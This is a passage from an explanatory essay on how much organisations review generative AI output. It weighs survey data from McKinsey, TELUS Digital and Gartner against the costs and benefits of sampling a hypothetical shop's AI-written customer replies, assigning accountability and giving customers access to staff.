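McKinsey's *The state of AI* surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all of the AI's output before use. A similar share said that employees checked 20% or less.

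This figure is more than two years old, and McKinsey's latest survey doesn't update it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether organisations had determined how and when a person should check outputs. An organisation could answer yes after deciding to check everything or almost nothing. They list this among the practices more common at organisations reporting large financial gains from AI.

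The share that reviews everything may well have fallen since 2024, because tools now produce more. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. People would find it hard to read every step such agents take.

Automatic checks aren't universal either. A TELUS Digital survey found that 56% of organisations planned to invest in AI assistants for staff, but only 32% had automated quality checks to monitor them (Nolan, 2026). TELUS Digital sells services to contact centres, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared.

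Reviewing everything can be worthwhile. In the 2024 survey, respondents in legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that their organisations reviewed every output. This fits the review rule, since a law firm may produce only a few dozen documents a day and lose a client over one false citation. But the surveys measure only how much organisations review, so one that spends ten seconds on each output counts as more careful than one that reads a tenth of its outputs properly.

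### Keeping a person when the numbers don't favour it

Accountability is one reason to keep a reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that an organisation can't meet its duty to review by pointing to the AI system. But a reviewer's approval means little if she had no time to read what she approved. The shop would do better to make one manager responsible for the filter's settings, the size of the sample and the response to errors. The manager can control these, but no one can take personal responsibility for 10,000 replies a day.

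A person should make some decisions even if she is no more accurate than the software. A customer whose account the shop is about to close for suspected fraud may reasonably want somebody to consider her explanation. The shop can count unfair treatment as part of the loss when it applies the rule, but any figure in pounds will be arbitrary. It can instead have a person handle these cases and accept the cost.

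Gartner reports that 87% of customers consider access to a person essential when a company uses generative AI in customer service. The figure appears to come from its survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. People may call something essential in a survey and rarely use it. Gartner also advises companies not to force customers through several failed AI conversations before they can reach a person.

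This is an argument for giving customers a visible way to reach staff, which doesn't require anyone to read replies in advance. A reviewer customers never see can't make them feel heard. A customer who objects also gives staff information that the filter lacks. If a quarter of the 44 people who get a bad reply ask for a person, staff can correct 11 mistakes without searching through good replies to find them, but the other 33 customers may not know that anything is wrong.

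The best argument for some checking that appears unprofitable is that people learn from it. The shop's daily sample of 200 passed replies costs £400 and directly avoids about £59 in losses. But if reviewers discovered that the tool was using last year's returns deadline, and that this caused 15 bad replies a day, correcting one document would save the shop £3,000 a day.

This benefit depends on somebody acting on the result, but it doesn't require a large permanent team. To preserve people's skill, Conklin and colleagues propose giving them more cases to review directly when they have time. The shop could likewise have reviewers read extra passed replies on quiet afternoons. The shop would still need to check a small random sample on busy days, or it would never see the mistakes its tool makes during a sale.
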